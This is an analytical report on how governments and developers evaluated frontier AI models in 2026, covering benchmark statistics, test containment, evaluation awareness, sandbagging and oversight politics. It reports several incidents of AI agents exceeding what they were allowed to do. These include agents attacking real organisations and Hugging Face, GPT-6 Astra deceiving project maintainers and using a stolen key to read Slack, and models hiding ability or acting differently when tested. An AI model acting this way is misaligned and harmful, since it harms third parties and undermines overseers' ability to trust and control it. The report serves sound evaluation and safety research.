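CAISI ran the open-weight model on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It also committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

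| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
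| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI turned these scores into a single number using a method borrowed from school examinations. Every model gets an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 got 999 points and DeepSeek 800, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus would succeed about 75% of the time. CAISI calculated the eight-month figure by comparing such scores with the release dates of earlier models.

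One objection is that the gap depends on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine, and nearly all of its disadvantage comes from hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. Someone who wants a model for science and mathematics could reasonably say that DeepSeek isn't behind Opus 4.6.

CAISI has a decent answer. The mathematics scores are so close to 100% that they barely distinguish the models. PortBench and this version of the puzzles aren't public, so the models are less likely to have seen the answers, and a developer that had trained on public benchmarks would look worst on these tests. The answer would be stronger if outsiders could check PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself and had not yet fully described in public.

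CAISI's results have smaller problems too. It estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks. It also concedes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, software and computing limit. The same limit applied to every model, but it may not have hurt them all equally.

Readers might also distrust CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese products because its government competes with China. But CAISI did report some results that favoured DeepSeek. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Britain's AISI also found DeepSeek behind, though its estimate of four to seven months was somewhat smaller than CAISI's and covered only hacking.

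In its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. It concluded that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost and security. The gap was particularly large in security. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

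This comparison may favor the American models, because a company that runs its own model can add filters that a downloaded copy lacks. But the 94% is still the relevant figure for a firm that downloads DeepSeek.

### Opposite results on GPT-6 Astra

The most interesting disagreement is about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI judged it better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra never tried to attack the computers running it when the company's honeypot test tempted it to.

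AISI tested a different temptation, modelled on incidents that summer in which models taking hacking tests attacked real software projects. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, AISI built a simulation in which the model faces a difficult hacking task, earlier attempts have failed, and somebody seems to have left the internet connection on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so Astra couldn't hurt anyone.

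In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra attacked targets that weren't part of its task. In some runs it made up identities to deceive the people in charge of a software project. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to two in 500 runs. AISI later reported that Astra attacked such targets more often than earlier OpenAI models did, so AISI's ranking of the models on this kind of misbehaviour was the reverse of OpenAI's.

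Both results may be correct. OpenAI had planted two targets close to the assigned problem, whereas AISI's were out on the internet. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and Astra may have learned to avoid interfering with test equipment but not with third parties. Vague instructions may also explain some of the 12%, since the first version didn't say whether the internet was off limits. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the test was a simulation, and AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected Astra's behaviour.

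OpenAI knew that Astra could overstep. The company had replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with the new model, and its monitor flagged 34 serious cases, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. AISI found a worse form of the problem in a setting that OpenAI's honeypot test hadn't covered.

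OpenAI included AISI's result in the system card. Six days after the release, it expanded the card's warning that a test without failures doesn't prove that a model is reliable elsewhere.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. A tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 1%. But even a 1% failure rate would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses.

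If a model doesn't fail in n trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure. That is feasible if each trial takes a second, but not if each takes an AI agent all day.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which people will use the model. With Astra, for example, OpenAI could have repeated its own test a million times, bringing the upper limit ever closer to zero, and still learned nothing about the behaviour that AISI saw in 12% of runs. After a few hundred clean trials, a new kind of test is usually more useful than another thousand runs of the old one.

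The failure rate in testing understates the risk from attackers, because they can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, 300 attempts give an attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. Once attackers find a universal jailbreak, they can reuse it, so the failure rate in testing is then of little use for predicting how often attacks will succeed.

### Estimating what everyone missed

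When two teams have searched the same system, the overlap between their lists of problems gives a rough idea of how many problems both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose a company finds 40 flaws and government testers find 30, with 12 flaws on both lists. The company has found 12 of the government's 30, or 40%. If the government's 30 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the company has probably found about 40% of the total, which makes the total 100:

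40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the two teams have found 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves about 42 of the estimated 100 still unfound. This estimate is loose because only 12 flaws were found by both teams. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 97, with a 95% range from about 65 to 129.

The estimate is too low when testers think alike. If both teams learned from the same courses and use the same tools, they will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same strange ones. Suppose they share 24 flaws instead of 12. The estimated total falls to 50, and since the teams have found 46 flaws between them, only four appear to be left, though the true total might still be 100. Two teams that agree almost completely may have done a thorough job or may have the same blind spots, and it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone.

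The estimate can also be too high. Anthropic gave government testers its list of known vulnerabilities so that they wouldn't have to search blindly. This is a sensible use of a few weeks of expert time, but it discourages the testers from finding the same flaws again, so the overlap shrinks and the estimated total becomes far too high. OpenAI's practice of fixing flaws between rounds causes a similar problem, because the second team can't find flaws that have already been fixed.

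To use the method properly, the two teams would have to search the same version separately and then compare their lists. They could publish their two totals and the overlap without describing any attacks. Neither company's 2025 account gives the overlap, so it's impossible to say whether the government had found most of what remained or only a small part.

### The results nobody sees

The 2025 findings are public mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about them. NIST and AISI both referred readers to the companies' posts for details. A company has much more reason to describe a flaw that it fixed within a day than one that it couldn't fix. It is also unlikely that anyone would announce that government testers spent a month on a model and found nothing new. Omitting unfixed flaws makes government testing look less useful than it is, while omitting tests that found nothing new makes it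 look more useful, and there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

The American record is especially one-sided. All the 2026 model assessments that NIST lists among its centre's publications are of Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The centre hasn't published comparable reports on the American models it tested this year. The NSA's tests are classified, so their results aren't public.

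Government and company findings can't always be compared. Ticong reported that AISI had no early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, so there are no British pre-release findings for that model. Even in the best documented cases, no one knows whether the company would have found the flaw itself a month later. OpenAI might well have caught the two problems in ChatGPT Agent eventually, but customers were already using the product.

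## Making a test realistic, contained and repeatable

OpenAI and AISI probably got opposite results on GPT-6 Astra because they tested it in different environments. Test builders have to balance realism, containment and repeatability. A realistic environment gives the model what an attacker would have, including working tools and a live internet connection. Containment means cutting such connections so that nobody outside gets hurt. Repeatability means fixing everything in advance so that another laboratory can run the same test and compare results.

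A live internet connection makes a test more realistic but harder to contain or repeat. Websites change, so a model that finds a useful page in July may not find it in October, and its score will fall even though the model is the same. Testers can instead copy pages and software onto the test network beforehand, but they have to guess what the model will need. If it would have used something they left out, its score will be too low.

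### One test in Inspect

AISI released Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, in 2024. A tester might want to know, for example, whether a model can break into a practice web server and read a secret code stored there.

The tester first writes the task, which consists of instructions for the model, the correct code, and the files needed to build the server. Inspect then starts an isolated machine, usually a container (a sealed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs). Each run gets a fresh copy, so nothing left over from one attempt can help the next. The model usually runs elsewhere, often on its developer's servers, and Inspect passes messages between it and the container. Only the model's commands run inside the container, so the tester has to contain only those commands.

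Next, the tester chooses the tools. A typical set lets the model type commands, run short programs and submit an answer. The model writes down its plan, issues a command, reads the output and decides on the next step. It continues until it submits the right code or reaches a limit. The tester can limit time, cost, submissions and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Without a limit on submissions, a model could get a four-digit code by guessing.

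*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares AI agents at attacking and defending computer systems. The researchers ran every model in Inspect with the same kind of agent and changed only the tools between attack and defence. They set a cost limit for each run but didn't tell the agents about it, so an agent would do the same things in the first $5 whether the limit was $5 or $50. The researchers could therefore run each test once at the highest limit and work out how the agent would have done at any lower one.

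Finally, a scorer compares the submitted code with the correct one, and Inspect saves a log of every message, command and result. Testers can use the log to check whether the model got the code without breaking in, for example by finding it in a file that the tester forgot to delete. Testers also repeat the run, usually with different results each time. "Repeatable" therefore means that another laboratory should get a similar success rate, even if the model types different commands in every run.

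In June 2026, AISI also published an Engineering Playbook describing the rest of its testing software. AISI suggests that other organisations use the playbook as a plan for building their own test platforms. A developer with the same task files can run the same test as a government, so the state's advantage at this stage comes from the tasks it keeps secret rather than from better technology.

### Scoring an attack on a simulated network

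AISI uses narrow tasks to test particular skills, such as the few needed to break into one server. A real attack may take days and involve many machines, so AISI also uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack without help.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step test set in a company network. The network has about 20 machines on four connected subnetworks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. AISI groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and gives the model credit for each one it reaches (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

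Partial credit is useful because few models pass all nine milestones. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing all nine would be 39% (0.9 to the ninth power). At 95%, it would be 63%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore produce a large increase in completed attacks, and a tester who recorded only completions might see no progress for a year and then a sudden rise.

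The average number of steps can also mislead. One model might get stuck at step 16 every time, while another finishes half its attempts and fails at the start of the rest. Both would average 16 steps, but only the second could steal the data. Testers therefore need to report both the average and the share of attempts completed.

The network is easier to attack than a real one, partly because nobody defends it and partly because the designers deliberately left a way through. Adding human defenders would make the test more realistic but harder to repeat, because people get tired and learn from earlier attacks. An automated defender would be more consistent, though a model might learn to beat that particular program.

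OpenAI took a more realistic approach when it had Astra attack a widely used browser. The drawback is that nobody knows in advance whether real software has a usable flaw, whereas the tester knows that an attack on a simulated network is possible. A failed attack on the browser may therefore mean that the browser is secure, not that the model lacks skill.

### Agents that reached real systems

OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported at the time that Hugging Face had fended the agents off, but *AI Safety* (2026), which reviews the summer's incidents, says the agents compromised it. Some of the agents had risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group.

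The first three incidents that Anthropic disclosed that summer involved six test runs, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026). The instructions falsely told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic reported that the models responded differently to signs that the targets were real, but warned that this wasn't a controlled comparison. The six runs also don't show how often such incidents happen, since Anthropic reported them because something had gone wrong.

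The British government's own incident is the best documented. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

These percentages aren't a fair comparison of the two models. In some runs, an error in AISI's instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused what it had left. Starting each run on a clean machine doesn't prevent this if the agents can leave things on the internet.

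AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment. None of AISI's agents tried to break into its other systems. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

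The behaviour began on July 25, but AISI's general security monitoring didn't detect it until July 28. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it. It had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

After the incident, AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring, and reviewed the design of its tests. Testers must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be routine in such tests. The delay mattered because developers released several new models during the two-month pause.

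Other governments are drawing similar lessons. The Australian guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent might misuse its tools, to give it passwords that expire quickly, and to practise shutting a test down. It also warns against relying only on instructions or the model's own safeguards. Clearer instructions made attacks on outside targets much rarer in AISI's later simulations with Astra but didn't stop them completely, which supports that warning.

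*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* adds that testers should decide in advance who will stop a test, tell the victims and preserve the evidence. This is particularly important when a developer's model runs on somebody else's machines, because each side may assume the other is watching.

A state facility arguably needs stricter containment than a developer. If a government's AI agent attacks a company abroad, the attack could cause diplomatic as well as security problems. The government may also lose access to models. Anthropic, for example, paused some outside hacking tests after AISI's incident. Developers face a different difficulty, because their models can cause trouble throughout training, when no formal test is running. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any major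 reinforcement learning run.

### How a weak setup hides ability

Containment makes it harder to measure what a model can do, because every tool a tester removes for safety is one a real attacker could have used. But testers can also underestimate a model on a perfectly safe machine if they give it poor instructions or too little computing power.

Folkerts and colleagues (2026) found that raising the limit on The Last Ones from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The models and the network stayed the same, and the operator needed a larger budget but no extra skill. An agency that stopped at 10 million tokens could have missed a large part of what the models could do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reuses the earlier runs from Folkerts and colleagues.

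A generous budget doesn't help if the model stops early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that each finished with more than half of their main computing budget unused. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own automated reviewer had rejected the work again. On another benchmark, the testers told GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early, a simple elicitation technique that a criminal could also use.

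Repeated attempts also matter. A defender reasonably cares about the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in many attempts, while a customer who wants the job done the first time cares about the success rate of a single attempt.

A test score reflects the whole setup. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a success rate as depending on the model, the tasks, the information available to it, the environment, the surrounding software and the budget. A press release that gives only the model's name and a percentage leaves out most of these details.

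Elicitation also conflicts with repeatability. A prompt that works well for one company's model may work badly for another's, so giving both the same prompt can be unfair. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly suggests that testers always grade answers in the same way, but may adjust the prompts and settings for each model if they want to find the most it can do. They should record every change so that readers can judge whether each model got a fair chance.

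Too much adjustment causes the opposite error. A tester who tries 50 prompts on the same 100 questions and reports the best result has partly fitted the prompt to those questions, and the model will probably do worse on new ones. The tester can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

Developers are better placed than government testers to elicit a model's full capabilities because they know how they trained it, can retrain it, and have plenty of computing power. But they have a reason to stop early when a higher score would trigger costly safeguards. Government testers have no such incentive, though they may run out of money or time.

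### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a particular problem for tests of honesty or obedience, because a model that behaves well only under observation will pass them.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both and asked which were tests. The score was the chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one set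 of automated audits. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they are probably at least as good at spotting tests.

In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it put an agent in an isolated machine and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

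Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real tasks, but it recognises 80% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only 1% of test runs (5% of the remaining 20%). A million runs would give a very precise estimate of that 1%, but the real rate would still be five times higher.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. An agent that thinks it is attacking a fictional company may do things it would refuse to do to a real one. AISI can't yet say how far Mythos 5 believed it was in a fictional scenario during the July incident. *AI Safety* concludes from the agents' written reasoning that in many of the summer's incidents they had some sense that they were doing something bad but found a way to justify it. If so, believing the scenario was fictional only partly excuses their behavior. But written reasoning isn't always a reliable account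 of why a model did something.

Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognize by removing clues, such as file names that mention a benchmark, or by building the test from real work, as OpenAI did when it replayed its own staff's coding tasks. Replaying real work is much easier for a developer, which has millions of genuine conversations, than for a government, which may have no right to see any. Containment makes a test easier to recognize, whoever runs it, because a model that can't reach most of the internet has a strong hint that it is being tested.

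Testers can also examine the model's internals. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Few outside testers get the access needed to do this.

Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, needs other methods. In one exercise, AISI evaluated ten ways to detect it. Retraining the model on a correct example was among the more promising, because it restored abilities that had been hidden. But it also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score after retraining doesn't prove that a model was. None of these methods is good enough yet for good behaviour in a test to prove that the model would behave the same way in real use.

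### Whether two laboratories agree

If a test is repeatable, two laboratories should get about the same result, but chance can produce large differences even when their setups are identical. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 30% on a simulated network and each laboratory runs it ten times. There is about a 22% chance that their numbers of successes will differ by three or more, such as one against four. With 100 runs each, their success rates would usually be within 13 percentage points of each other. But at 100 million tokens per run, the two laboratories could use up to 20 billion tokens to test a single model.

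The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tries to reduce the differences that aren't due to chance. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

The Network has published three joint exercises, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. An exercise on languages and hacking followed in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. The United States took part in the first two but not the third, and the Network doesn't appear to have published another since.

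*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports on the third exercise, in which Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain led the work on hacking. In Singapore's part, the institutes tested two models as agents in nine languages and used two other models to judge the agents' behaviour. People then checked the transcripts and could see the AI judges' verdicts as they did so. This saves time, but it may also make people and AI judges appear to agree more than they would if they worked separately.

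The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, not to rank the two models. This is a reasonable aim for institutes new to the work. But when members divide up the languages, the exercise doesn't show whether they would get the same result on the same task. To find out, several members would have to run identical tests separately and publish the spread of their results.

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 didn't do this either, because the two institutes published a single set of results. Those results varied a lot between models:

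| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | Not stated |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the best two closed models finished it in six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps each model completed is more informative. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by only about three tasks on ExploitBench, but its larger lead on the simulated network supports the same ranking.

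The institutes published these results a week after Kimi K3 came out, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models. They switched off the extra safeguards on the American models, and Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so the gap between them probably isn't due to refusals.

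CAISI and AISI also separately estimated how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the leading American models. The difference between their estimates may come partly from the choice of subjects and partly from the choice of tests, and only a joint exercise could separate the two effects.

### Guidance from the Network, NIST and AISI

By February 2026, the Network's members had agreed that evaluations should be repeatable in principle and that reports should explain what elicitation the testers had done. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the unsettled questions, including how much testers should publish. Publishing full methods makes a test easier to repeat, but for dangerous subjects it also helps people cause harm.

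AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes some progress the members had made when they met in Seoul in July. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding items such as hacking datasets and jailbreaks. France's institute recommended starting with light tests and going deeper only if they show something worrying. That would save a small agency a lot of money, but light tests can miss abilities that appear only with a large budget. The Network calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good practice.

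The Network also completed its first guidance document that month. It covers automated tests of models, but not tests of whether models help people do harm, red-teaming, or most of the problems specific to testing agents. The members plan to work on agents next, which is the right priority given what happened that summer.

NIST's draft AI 200-2, released in August 2026, is meant to help organisations choose suitable tests. It sets out a four-stage method for building a custom assessment called a "TEVV-Athlon" (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). An organisation starts with what it wants to know, then puts the system through a set of "events" and uses "tools" to collect data. The data feed into "blocks", each related to something the organisation wants to measure.

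A hospital could, for example, test a note-taking assistant on recorded consultations, then watch doctors use it and count how often they correct it. The hospital would learn more from this than from a general medical exam, but a second hospital that chose different events couldn't easily compare its results with the first hospital's. NIST wants the method to work for everything from simple statistical models to agents, so it leaves many of the hard choices to the user.

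AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 12, 2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their models. AISI wants to work with developers and other governments' technical bodies, including CAISSI, on practices that could later become formal standards.

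AISI isn't asking for these practices to be compulsory. Developers control the environments where they train and first use their models, so AISI needs their help to learn what happens there. A state can build its own realistic, well-contained laboratory, but can't use it to observe a model still running inside a company.

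## Who controls the results and who can act on them

A well-built test protects nobody unless someone learns the result and can act on it. It helps to compare testers by who receives their results, who may publish them, who can delay or stop a release, and who checks the tester. An assessor with a strong right to publish may have no power to delay a release, and an agency that can take a model off the market may not have to explain why.

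| Tester | Who hears the result | Who may publish it | Who can delay or stop a release | Who checks the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own staff and leaders | The developer; California requires a summary | The developer | Assessors it invites; state authorities, for its published claims |
| Outside assessor | The developer, and usually the public | The assessor, after any redactions | The developer | Mostly its readers |
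| CAISI (now CAISSI) | The developer and other agencies | CAISI, until officials told it to pause in June 2026 | The developer | The Commerce Department, the White House and Congress |
| US classified process | The agencies involved; the developer "as appropriate" | The government, but the results are classified | The developer, unless the government uses other powers | Officials and members of Congress who can see secrets |
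| UK AISI | The developer and the British government | AISI, on terms that aren't public | The developer | Ministers and Parliament |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission and the developer | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | The Commission, once the model is on the EU market | EU courts |

In every row but the last, the release is normally up to the developer, and so are any fixes.

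### CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had headed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department spokesman said Fall brought the scientific leadership the centre needed. An official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Mitchell says Burns was still going through onboarding, so the accounts differ on whether he had started the job.

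In May, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then took the announcement down a few days later. Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, reports that the White House had asked CAISI to remove it because it would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning to sign. Officials also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

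The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's story, links the pause to growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which doesn't explain why CAISI had to stop publishing.

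Concern about misuse is a good reason to hold back an unfixed flaw or a detailed biology result, but not to stop all reports. The flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent became public after OpenAI had fixed them, and a similar delay would have removed most of the danger.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from his office, gives the full text. Budd argued that published findings help other researchers and the firms that build tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role and asked only that the centre publish "to the extent possible", so the letter is hard to dismiss as an attack on the administration or on secrecy in general.

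The centre published results on Kimi K3 in July, so the pause wasn't total, but its only public assessments this year are of Chinese models. When a government publishes findings only about foreign products, readers can't tell whether it is equally strict with domestic ones.

The White House finished its framework for reviewing models in August and also kept it from the public. Forlini couldn't establish whether it did so for national security, to avoid comment from outside experts, or for some other reason. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. CBS News (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished.

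The closest thing to an official reason is the comment to Axios that material needn't go to everyone just because it is unclassified. If the framework is unclassified, secrecy law doesn't stop the White House from publishing it. Gold also reports the defence that the administration wants to stay flexible while the technology changes quickly. But a government can publish a document and still revise it, as NIST regularly does with its drafts.

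By October the White House was also planning to take over some of the centre's management. Reuters, citing The Information, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it about six months earlier, around the time Burns joined and left. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its decisions on AI.

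In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry, according to the AP story on ABC News. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI, pointing instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and the report he had commissioned on AI risks.

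The defenders have a point, because a centre that nobody listens to isn't much use. Britain's AISI is also close to its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and according to Transformer such links have made AISI more influential than CAISI. But AISI still publishes, even about its own mistakes, as it did after its agents attacked real organisations in July. The loss of CAISI's public reports therefore seems more worrying than the change in who its staff answer to. If CAISI published regularly, outsiders would at least have a chance of noticing when a finding was missing.

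### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The NSA director helps set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. In the proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu argues that combining these two jobs weakens the scheme's credibility because no qualified outsider can catch errors.

Suppose a benchmark has a broken task that no model can solve, so every model scores too low. If a very capable model fell just short of the threshold, an independent judge might ask what had gone wrong. The people who wrote the benchmark are less likely to ask, because they already believe in it and finding the fault would embarrass them.

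The NSA officially shares the first job with the Treasury and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, but the other two agencies may not be much of a check on it. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials by June 2026, and it hadn't had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The Treasury knows about threats to banks but has less expertise in AI. The NSA probably has the most technical knowledge of the three, although the Brennan Center notes that it went through a political purge of its leadership in 2025.

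One argument for involving the NSA is that people need security clearances to judge whether a model meets a secret threshold. The NSA has plenty of people with both the clearance and the skill. Budd's letter describes the agency's expertise as critical, and Gold reports that some officials want to route testing through it.

This reply is correct, but it shows only that the judge needs a clearance, not that the judge should also have helped write the standard. Staff at CAISI, or at the research centres that Liu wants to use, can hold clearances too. Some people in Gold's account go further and say that only CAISI has the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would be an obstacle.

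The NSA also has its own interest in the models. It breaks into foreign networks, so a model that finds software flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. In April, Mitchell relayed an Axios report that the agency was already using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations. The NSA might welcome a reason to get new models early, or prefer to keep quiet about a flaw it could exploit. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but the public can't check whether the framework stops the NSA from using a submitted model in its own operations.

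### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that buys AI may want to test a product it depends on leniently, or to use a bad result as leverage in a contract negotiation. If it is also fighting the developer in court, people will doubt even a fair result.

The Defense Department is a customer of Anthropic, but in February 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms restricting the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the official who decides whether Anthropic's models are dangerous enough to count as covered works for the department that made the designation.

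The courts have split on the designation. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one version of it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld a parallel version, made under a different law, by two votes to one on September 25, and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

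The Commerce Department could get Fable 5 taken offline only because Anthropic kept control of it, yet the Pentagon considers much the same kind of control a risk.

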